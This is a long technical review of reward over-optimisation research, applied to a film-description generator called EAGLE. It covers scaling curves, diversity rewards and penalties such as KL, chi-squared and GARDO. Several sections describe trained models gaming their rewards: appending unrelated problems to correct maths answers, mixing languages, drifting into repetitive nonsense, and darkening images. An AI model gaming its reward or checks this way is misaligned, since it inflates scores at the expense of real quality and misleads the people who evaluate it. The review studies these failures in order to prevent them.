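The result would count as over-optimisation if, for most random seeds, the reward encoder's score rose from one saved policy to a later one while the raters' preference fell by more than sampling error. Detecting a fall in preference from 70% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 350 comparisons per saved policy, nearly three times the number of raters Tennenholtz and colleagues had.

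The held-out encoder would help to identify the cause. If its score fell along with the raters' preference, the policy probably exploited errors specific to the first encoder. If its score kept rising while the raters' preference fell, the two encoders might share an error, or the cause might be the old ratings or the weight on novelty. If the reward rose while the held-out score and the raters' preference stayed level, the policy would not be improving, but this would not yet be over-optimisation.

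## Experiments in which policies exploited learned scores

No one appears to have run such an experiment on EAGLE, but researchers have tracked a learned score alongside a separate measure of quality in other systems. Gao and colleagues published the best-known curves comparing the two in 2022, for language models that follow written instructions. The models are now old and the rewards did not come from a fixed encoder, but later work still starts from their description of how over-optimisation develops.

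### A large reward model as the judge

Tracing the whole curve takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for validation. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

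They then optimised answers for a proxy's score, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the average gold score well:

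best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

For best-of-n sampling, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, and the policy would be no better than at the start when the divergence reaches 25. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If these formulas hold, a policy stays better than its starting point long after over-optimisation has begun, so EAGLE's before-and-after test could easily have missed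 the over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, because it gives an infinite slope there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

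The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to real judges because reward models' scores are substantially correlated. A proxy's mistakes could appear smaller when measured with another reward model than when judged by a person.

### Larger proxies, more data and longer training

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

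More data also helped, but less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, even if one is accurate because of its size and the other because of its data.

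A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started out better. This result is tentative because it comes from only two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score. The divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

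### The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. In separate runs, they varied the penalty's strength to test whether a penalised policy would earn a higher gold score than an unpenalised one at the same distance from the starting policy.

The gold score depended only on the KL divergence, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect was like stopping training early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores without improving the answers.

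A developer who knows roughly where the gold score peaks can use a penalty to keep the policy near that point. But the penalty does not show where the peak is, and in these runs it did not raise the peak score. If the same were true of EAGLE, its penalty would limit how far the policy moved but would not lead to better films at any given distance.

This result may not generalise far. Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that it is particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also implicitly penalises moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

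### How much protection more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the gold score depends on the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one four years later. In their theoretical model, described earlier, either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M limits the possible gain. If data is the limit, the highest achievable gold score should grow with √(log M).

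To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select answers to 128 new prompts, from up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that its selected answers reached at any number of candidates.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). The evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the law still explained around 95% of the variation.

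Returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow in line with log M, which allows about 0.69 more for each doubling of the data. Going much further risks over-optimisation, while stopping much sooner misses some of the possible gain.

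The results don't show the threshold near 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues observed. The smooth curve closely fits even the new study's smallest datasets, which were well below that size.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The law therefore describes the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. More comparisons on the same prompts might help less. For EAGLE's encoder, the equivalent of adding prompts would be adding different films, and the supply of films with ratings is limited. Extra ratings for a film already in the training data make its embedding more accurate but don't add variety.

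Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They selected from answers that the reference policy had already written, or reweighted them to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both procedures are limited to those answers, whereas a trained policy can learn to produce text that the reference policy would almost never write.

### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

The proxies in both these studies were language models with a final layer that outputs a number. That number comes from an internal vector, but training adjusts the whole network to predict which answer is better. EAGLE's score comes from embeddings that record ratings, and part of that score rewards distance. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more closely comparable method, DQO (diversity quality optimisation).

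DQO aims to keep trained chatbots from giving nearly the same answer every time. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers and a ready-made encoder embeds them. The diversity score is the determinant of the matrix of dot products between the embeddings, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0 when the embeddings are identical and 1 when they are at right angles.

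Average distance is a simpler measure of diversity than the determinant, but a policy can score well on it by producing two groups of near-copies that are far apart. When Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city 100 times, a model trained without a diversity reward chose Tokyo 97 times. One trained with average distance chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. One trained with the determinant, which is zero whenever two embeddings coincide, recommended 11 different cities. The choice of diversity measure affected what the policy learned, even though all of the answers were sensible.

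The policy exploited a different loophole when Chen and colleagues applied DQO to school mathematics problems. They initially rewarded a correct final answer and added the diversity reward. The policy learned to solve the problem and then write about something else. In one example, it correctly calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The extra text could not make the answer wrong, but it moved the embedding away from those of the other solutions.

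DQO's formula determines how much reward the extra text could add. Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table, take the logarithm of the determinant, and reward each answer by the amount it adds to the result. With four answers per prompt and the default weight, an answer identical to the other three receives log 1.25, or about 0.22. An answer whose embedding is at right angles to the others receives log 2, or about 0.69. If a correct answer is worth 1, the policy can gain up to 0.47 by making its text different. Correct solutions to the same problem tend to be alike, so adding irrelevant text is an easy way to gain some of this reward.

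Chen and colleagues tried to close the loophole by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, so that text on an unrelated subject would earn less. The policy then produced text that was only superficially related to the prompt. After a problem about how long Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it gave the correct answer of five hours, then made up and solved a problem about Bobby's dog. Withholding the diversity reward from wrong answers would not have helped, because the answers were right.

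Chen and colleagues say that the behaviour disappeared only after they replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that judged the whole response. Their evidence shows that a policy can learn these tricks, but they print one example of each and do not report how often either occurred.

### The same reward without the loophole

With the reward model in place, DQO provides evidence that embedding-based rewards can work. Its policy solved 76.3% of the mathematics problems on the first attempt, about the same as the 76.8% solved by a policy trained without the diversity reward. With ten attempts each, the DQO policy solved 91.2% and the other solved 87.9%, which suggests that the DQO policy's variety was useful. Three different encoders gave similar results.

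On general instructions, the average quality score rose from 5.65 to 5.92 while the answers became more varied. That score seems to come from the same reward model used in training, so it is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. Diversity measures based on word overlap, which do not depend on the encoder, also improved. In a small human study with 18 prompts, the average preference for DQO on diversity was about 0.66, where 0.5 is a tie.

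These gains depended on keeping the diversity reward within bounds. Adding 1 to the diagonal stops the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity when answers are alike. When Chen and colleagues added only 0.1, the diversity of answers to general instructions rose sharply, but their quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 5.92 instead of 6.56 for the same standard setting.) By the calculation above, the most an answer can gain by differing from the others rises from 0.47 to about 2.1 with this change, while the quality reward is scaled to a maximum of about 1.

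The size of the bonus can't be the whole explanation. On the mathematics task, Chen and colleagues also tried five times the usual weight with the full 1 on the diagonal. With these settings, an answer could gain up to about 2.35 by being different, yet accuracy was 77.7%, slightly above the usual level. Perhaps mathematics problems allow less low-quality variety, or perhaps the steep penalty for similar answers did more damage than the overall size of the reward.

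### Distance without a judge of quality

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with no set topic among three copies of a language model. The vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings of the conversation soon stopped moving away from where they had started. In one of 13 attempts to prevent this, Kong and colleagues trained the model during the conversation, rewarding it only for moving away from what it and the other copies had already written.

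At each step the model produced six possible continuations, each with the reward

0.7 log(1 − s₁) + 0.3 log(1 − s₂)

where s₁ measures similarity to recent and concurrent messages and s₂ measures similarity to the start of the conversation. (A small constant keeps the logarithms finite.) If both similarities fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward rises by about 1.6. A further fall to 0.1 adds only about 0.6. Unlike EAGLE's novelty term, this reward gives less and less for extra distance. The only thing in the training objective that favoured readable text was a KL-style penalty, which tied the model to its original version.

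Kong and colleagues ran this three times for 200 rounds. The average distance from the first ten rounds rose by 0.403 compared with untrained models, a large and statistically significant change. But nearly all of the change happened early. When they measured distance from the second ten rounds, the increase was 0.094 and no longer significant. The vocabulary stopped growing, and the transcripts were full of short, repeated, often nonsensical patterns.

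Each run ended up repeating different nonsense, so the distance between runs also rose, by 0.259. This was the only intervention that significantly increased that distance, so it would have seemed the most successful to someone who looked only at that measure.

An encoder that places all nonsense in the same region can give some protection, as discussed earlier for films. Kong and colleagues saw roughly this effect in another experiment, when they made word choice much more random. Vocabulary grew up to 36-fold, but both distances fell close to zero. Training on distance defeated the protection because it reinforced whatever text the encoder placed far away.

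The result also shows a limitation of held-out encoders. An encoder that had no part in training would probably still place ordinary conversation far from the same few words repeated, and this would be correct. The original encoder, too, may have made no error. The reward was for difference, while the researchers wanted coherent new ideas, and the problem was revealed only by counting the vocabulary and reading the transcripts.

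### Images that got worse as their scores rose

Image generators show a similar pattern without any reward for novelty. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on scores from two learned models. Images became over-saturated when HPSv2 was the reward. With UnifiedReward, the score rose throughout training while the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, so its score comes directly from the embeddings of the image and the prompt. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that judges the image and does not simply compare embeddings, so the failure doesn't depend on an embedding-based score.

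Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO generates a group of images for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This turns scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same values, so the policy learns as much from trivial differences as from large ones. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. If the trivial differences reflect a slight preference for dark images, the policy will keep making its images darker.

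As a remedy, they have another model compare the images in pairs, and they use each image's win rate as its reward. They report that this greatly reduces reward hacking and improves overall results by 5.84% on their own benchmark, which uses a Gemini model as the judge.

Pref-GRPO attributes the improvement to win rates being more spread out than scores. This is only partly convincing, because the method also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. If the pairwise judge ranks the four images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the final values are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The improvement must come from something else. The pairwise judge may rank similar images more accurately. Win rates also limit the influence of a single extreme score. If the best image scored 0.760 instead of 0.703, its value would rise to 1.73 under ordinary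 GRPO but stay at 1.34 with win rates.

EAGLE's training algorithm subtracts a baseline but does not divide by a standard deviation, so small differences in score lead to small updates. Even so, a consistent bias in the encoder would still add up over 30,000 steps.

### Why the outcomes differed

The studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to show which condition mattered most. The table omits Aouad and colleagues, who did not train a policy.

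| Experiment | Part of the reward computed from embeddings | Check outside the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | None | Gold reward model | Quality rose, then fell |
| Chen and colleagues, final answer checked | Diversity | Reading the responses | Irrelevant text after correct answers |
| Chen and colleagues, whole response judged | Diversity | Problems solved, word overlap, small human study | More variety at similar quality |
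| Kong and colleagues | All of it | Vocabulary and transcripts | Repetitive, often nonsensical text |
| Wang and colleagues, single-image scores | All of it with HPSv2 | Looking at the images | Over-saturated or dark images |

The two versions of DQO on mathematics problems come closest to a controlled comparison. They used the same task and diversity reward, and differed mainly in whether the quality reward covered the whole response. This suggests that a reward for distance is much safer when a separate quality reward covers everything the policy writes. Kong and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since their reward did not measure quality and the text degenerated. But covering the whole output is not enough, because the scores in Gao and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' experiments did so and policies still exploited them.

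A fixed reference also prevents the policy from raising its score indefinitely by moving away from the target, but it protects only the features that the comparison covers. In the mathematics experiments, the reference was a number, so the policy could write anything after it. In ReDiF, the reference was a complete image from the teacher model, but artefacts still appeared because the encoders' embeddings didn't capture them. EAGLE has no reference because nobody has written the ideal description of a missing film.

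Training length could explain some of the successes. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so a short run can look safe under a reward that would fail later. On the summarisation task, Chen and colleagues made three passes over 8,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 190 batches, while EAGLE's policies trained for 30,000 steps. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the batches and the size of each update may differ. Still, DQO's good results don't show what would happen after much longer training.

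EAGLE resembles the experiments that failed in that predicted appeal and novelty both come from the same embedding, and no separate model judges the finished description during training. But EAGLE's policy can only request changes from a fixed rewriting model that normally produces fluent text, so endless repetition or an unrelated mathematics problem is unlikely. If the policy exploited the encoder, the result would more probably be a readable description of a film with features that the encoder overrates, which people would find harder to spot than nonsense.

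## Regularisation and limits on the score

Developers can try to prevent a policy from exploiting the encoder by restricting how far the policy moves, usually with a KL penalty, or by changing the score so that errors add less reward. We can calculate the KL penalty's effect exactly for an idealised policy.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose the policy can give any probability π(x) to each output x, and training maximises

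Σ π(x) U(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where U is the learned utility and β is the strength of the penalty. Define a new policy

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for U(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this result to compare any two outputs:

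π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)] × exp((U(x₁) − U(x₂))/β).

This formula does not include true value. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce two descriptions, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher score, even if the encoder ranks them wrongly.

In the artificial case used earlier, 1% of outputs score 5 but have a true value of −1, and the other 99% have accurate scores from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying each output's probability by exp(U/β) shifts the accurate outputs' average score to 1/β and gives them a total weight of 0.99 exp(1/(2β²)). The flawed outputs have a total weight of 0.01 exp(5/β). At β = 1 these weights are 1.63 and 1.48, so the flawed outputs receive about 48% of the probability. The expected true value is then 0.524 × 1 − 0.476 × 1, or about 0.05.

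| Penalty strength (β) | Share of flawed outputs | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 48% | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 4.9 | −0.90 |

Weakening the penalty always raises the expected score, but the true value peaks at about 0.37, when β is near 1.7. The penalty controls how far optimisation goes, but it does not correct the score.

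Best-of-n sampling can achieve a higher true value than a KL penalty at a similar KL divergence. With the penalty at β = 1, the divergence is about 1.8 and the true value is about 0.05. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of at most 1.84 and a true value of about 1.36. Best-of-n depends only on how outputs rank, so a flawed output that scores 5 has little advantage over one that scores 4. Under the KL penalty, an output's probability relative to the original policy grows exponentially with its score. The penalised policy therefore achieves the highest learned utility possible at a given divergence, but it also exploits large errors in that utility the most.

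### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before the true value has fallen too far. It is closely related to the KL penalty. Suppose that during training each output's probability changes at the rate

π(x) × (U(x) − Ū)

where Ū is the policy's current average score. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref(x) exp(tU(x)), which is the KL optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping at times 0.5, 1 and 2 therefore gives the same policies as penalties of strength 2, 1 and 0.5. Real training follows a less tidy path, but this helps to explain why the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments acted much like early stopping.

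With early stopping, one training run produces many saved versions whose outputs people can compare afterwards, whereas testing several penalty strengths takes a separate run for each. But a penalised policy settles down, so exactly when training ends matters less. Choosing the best setting for either method requires evidence from outside the score.

Constrained PPO is meant to have the same effect as early stopping. Developers first find, by experiment, the learned reward at which the true reward begins to fall, then train with a constraint that keeps the learned reward below that level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others and found that the learned reward stayed near its limit while the gold reward kept changing. Quality can change at a fixed score because a policy can replace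 real improvements with errors that raise the score by the same amount.

### What EAGLE's penalty restrains

EAGLE's penalty strength, α = 0.1, is substantial relative to the average utilities in the film experiments, which range only from 0.49 to 0.80. If the reference policy makes one sequence of edits a thousand times less often than another, then by the ratio formula the rarer sequence needs 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69, more utility to become equally likely. This is more than twice the width of that range, although utilities for individual films may vary more widely.

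The results also give a rough limit on how far the policy moved from the reference policy. Training raised the utility of the best policy from 0.51 to 0.74. If training improved the penalised objective, this gain of 0.23 was larger than 0.1 times the KL divergence, so the divergence was below 2.3. A policy that used only a tenth of the reference policy's edit sequences, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of about 2.3. The limit assumes that the penalty is a sum over the five edits. If it is an average, the limit is five times as large.

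The penalty applies to the edit requests, but it also indirectly constrains the finished descriptions. For a given description and request, the rewriting model behaves the same way whichever policy made the request. Passing two distributions of requests through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the trained and reference policies' finished descriptions is at most the divergence between their edit sequences.

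However, the reference policy's finished descriptions may already be far from the encoder's training data, because the rewriting model makes five substantial changes to the plot in a row. A policy might ask for a new setting, a younger hero, a second timeline, songs and a tragic ending. Each request is ordinary, and if the reference policy makes them just as often, the KL penalty is zero. The resulting film description could still be unlike any in the encoder's training data.

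### Penalties that grow faster for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x)²/π_ref(x) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is much larger than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy raised the probability of extreme outputs from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The KL divergence was about 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹, or 100,000.

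A limit on chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement in true value. Measure score and true value in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The score is then r times the true value plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't raise the average error by more than √χ². So

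gain in true value ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound of this form. Suppose the score and the true value have a correlation of r = 0.85 under the reference policy. If the score rises by 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true value must rise by at least 0.56 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is below zero and does not guarantee any improvement. Developers would have to estimate the correlation from human judgements.

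Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy's probabilities rise linearly rather than exponentially with the score, and drop to zero for low scores. In the artificial case, the true value peaks at about 1.08, compared with 0.37 under the KL penalty. If the chi-squared penalty is very weak, the policy still produces mostly flawed outputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, and report that this limits reward hacking better than a KL penalty on actions. In EAGLE, such a penalty would apply directly to the descriptions, but it would still compare them with the reference policy's descriptions rather than the encoder's training data.

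A chi-squared penalty could severely reduce novelty, because it penalises a policy for making rare outputs common, whether they are discoveries or errors. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of film once in a million attempts, and that kind of film would fill a real content gap. A policy that produced it one time in ten would have a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 1.1, but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000.

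### Staying where the score is reliable

A more direct approach is to define a region in which the encoder should be accurate and keep the search inside it. For searches among vectors, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest staying within a small distance ε of an existing film's embedding. Developers could adapt this to EAGLE by giving the lowest score to any description whose embedding is further away.

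This rule excludes every content gap with a measured distance of more than ε from the nearest film, however much people would want it. It also relies on the encoder, so a strange description passes if the encoder mistakenly places it next to a real film. ELM's search stayed near existing embeddings but still got poor results with raters, which shows that a vector near existing embeddings doesn't guarantee a good description.

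Dai and colleagues define the reliable region by the text instead. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, adds a second output to the reward model that learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses from the reward model's training data. A token is supported if its predicted probability is above zero. In practice the cut-off must be slightly higher, because a language model gives every token some probability.

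During training, the method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves other rewards unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. This guarantee is for the learned reward, so errors on supported text remain.

Their experiments used the same design as Gao and colleagues'. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 comparisons, and reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters were trained on the labels. These models agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.10% of those between unsupported responses, compared with 50% for guessing.

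During ordinary training, unsupported tokens became much more common at about the time the gold reward began to fall. With the new method they stayed rare, and the gold reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model. Policies trained with the method also reached larger KL divergences without over-optimisation than those trained with various KL penalties. Dai and colleagues conclude that the region near the starting policy does not match the region where the reward model is reliable. Their main evidence comes from a gold model, though, and human judges may be less consistent.

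For EAGLE, developers could train a similar predictor on the descriptions of existing films and give a low score to any rewrite containing text to which it assigns a very low probability. This could catch a rewrite that adds a sixth "reason to like", since the training descriptions have five. It would restrict novelty less than a limit on embedding distance, because a new story can consist entirely of ordinary sentences. But it would also miss some dangerous cases, because a film can pass if every sentence is plausible given the ones before it, even when the combination has no precedent in the ratings.

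### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

GARDO (He et al.), a method for image generators, applies a KL penalty only to images whose learned reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that score lower on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under two other reward models. If an image outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 20% on the others, the difference is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the largest differences.

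GARDO also periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt. In the experiment in the table, the reward was GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers and positions. HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences, was not used in training.

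| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weight | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO raised the training reward as much as training with no penalty did, and it avoided most of the fall in HPSv3. HPSv3 still ended below its starting level, though, and the ordinary KL penalty did better on it. Which result is better depends on how much the extra GenEval score matters. GenEval measures something users care about, so the gain from 0.81 to 0.95 may be a real improvement.

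A uniform penalty can hold back a useful ability that the reference policy almost entirely lacks. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the generators to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The untrained model succeeded 1% of the time. A model trained with a strong KL penalty reached 9%, one with no penalty reached 28%, and GARDO reached 38%. Addressing a content gap might require a similar departure from the reference policy.

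Replacing the reference policy has a risk, which the KL formula makes clear. If training reaches the optimum with strength β, adopts that policy as the new reference and repeats the process, the result is

π_ref(x) exp(2U(x)/β) / Z.

This is the optimum for a penalty half as strong. In the artificial case, two rounds at β = 2 would lower the true value from 0.35 to 0.05, and four would lower it to −0.90. GARDO's selective penalty may prevent some of this, but only if it is applied to the flawed outputs. When He and colleagues trained a generator to draw legible text, extending the run from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.75 to 9.51.

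### Capping the novelty term

The simplest change to EAGLE's score is to stop paying for distance beyond some limit. With a cap of c, the utility becomes

u · z + λ min(d₁ + d₂ + d₃, c).

The films at (3, 2) and (8, −8) in the earlier example both have a predicted rating of 4, but their distances sum to 6 and about 31. With λ = 1 and no cap, their utilities are 10 and about 35. Capping the distance sum at 6 gives both films a utility of 10, so the policy no longer gets a higher score by moving from the first to the second.

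A cap on the summed distances discounts some genuine novelty. Suppose one film has a predicted rating of 4.2 and distances that sum to 5, while another has a predicted rating of 4 and distances that sum to 12. With λ = 0.1, their utilities are 4.7 and 5.2. Capping the sum at 6 lowers the second utility to 4.6, so the first film now scores higher even though it is closer to existing films. This seems acceptable if both films are different enough from existing ones to count as content gaps.

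The cap must also be well above the distances that random encoder error produces. In the earlier example with 64-dimensional embeddings, an exact copy could appear 0.8 or 1.6 away from the original. If the formula used only the nearest film and capped the distance at 1.5, a copy with the larger error would earn the full novelty reward.

Developers would also need to cap the predicted rating, perhaps at five stars. The two caps together remove most of the advantage of very large errors, but a misjudged film can still tie with an excellent one.

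In the artificial case, capping scores at 2 raises the true value at β = 0.5 from −0.90 to about 1.25. Even with no penalty, a policy that chose among the top-scoring outputs in their original proportions would have a true value of about 1.34, although 31% of its outputs would be flawed. However, the capped score no longer separates an output worth 2 from one worth 3. This cap works because most accurate outputs score below it and the flawed ones score far above it. A cap of 5 would do nothing about the flawed outputs.

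Forcing every embedding to have length 1 caps the novelty term at 6λ. The search can still move in every direction, but the cap doesn't stop nonsense from looking new. In 64 dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so their unit vectors are about 1.41 apart. A description with a nearly random embedding would therefore have distances that sum to about 4.2, or 70% of the maximum.

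### Paying for novelty only above a quality threshold

Even when a novelty reward is capped, a low-quality output can still earn it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which gives a chatbot's response no diversity reward unless its quality is high enough. During training, the chatbot answers each prompt six times, under labels such as "role 1" and "role 2". An encoder embeds the answers, and each answer's diversity score is (1 − s)/2, where s is its cosine similarity to the closest other answer. The score is also capped, since it lies between 0 and 1.

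A separate reward model scores quality, and an answer that scores below a threshold gets no diversity reward, however unusual it is. The threshold for each prompt is based on five answers that the policy gives before training. It equals the lowest of their scores plus a fixed fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores. For example, if the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. The policy also receives a bounded reward for quality itself.

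With Qwen3-8B and its step-by-step reasoning switched off, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, and an embedding-based measure of diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Rewarding diversity alone made answers even more varied, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its role labels. Adding quality and diversity without a threshold gave a modest gain in diversity at a weight of 1. Weights of 10 and 100 gave larger gains but lowered accuracy when the model used the labels.

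The threshold did not prevent every loss of quality. With reasoning switched on, diversity on the NoveltyBench benchmark rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The quality judge alone wasn't enough, so the researchers also penalised excessive length, formatting errors and answers in the wrong language. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages to earn more reward.

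GARDO uses a related rule that multiplies an image's advantage over the group average by its distance from the nearest other image, but only when the advantage is positive. In the table above, adding this diversity weight raised HPSv3 as well as diversity. Rewarding distance therefore need not reduce quality when only above-average images receive the reward.

To use a threshold in EAGLE, developers would need a separate quality judge that reads the whole description. If they used the predicted rating instead, an encoder error that inflated the rating could also unlock the novelty reward. With a threshold, EAGLE would miss strange films that people would love but the judge scores poorly. Setting the threshold by the reference policy's weaker outputs, as MoDA does, should keep this loss fairly small. MoDA and GARDO compare new outputs with each other, whereas EAGLE has to compare a new film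 with existing ones, so their results don't show how well a threshold would work for content gaps.

### Judging whether two texts differ in meaning

Another option is to replace the distance measure with a classifier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on human judgements of whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. Its method, Darling, gives each response a diversity score equal to the share of other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun and the other two are different, the similar pair score 2/3 each and the others score 1. Darling multiplies this by a quality score, so an original but worthless response receives little reward.

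Once two texts count as different, moving them further apart does not increase the reward, so the policy has no incentive to do it. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot with 8 billion parameters gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench before training, 2.08 after training on quality alone and 5.49 after training with Darling. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, was 48.7% after training on quality alone and 55.2% with Darling.

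The Darling paper also tested a diversity measure based on the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy exploited this measure by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. First-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on quality alone and 26.9% for Darling. These tests compare a classifier that judges meaning with a measure of word overlap, so they don't show whether the classifier is harder to exploit than embedding distance. The classifier is also a learned model that can make mistakes.

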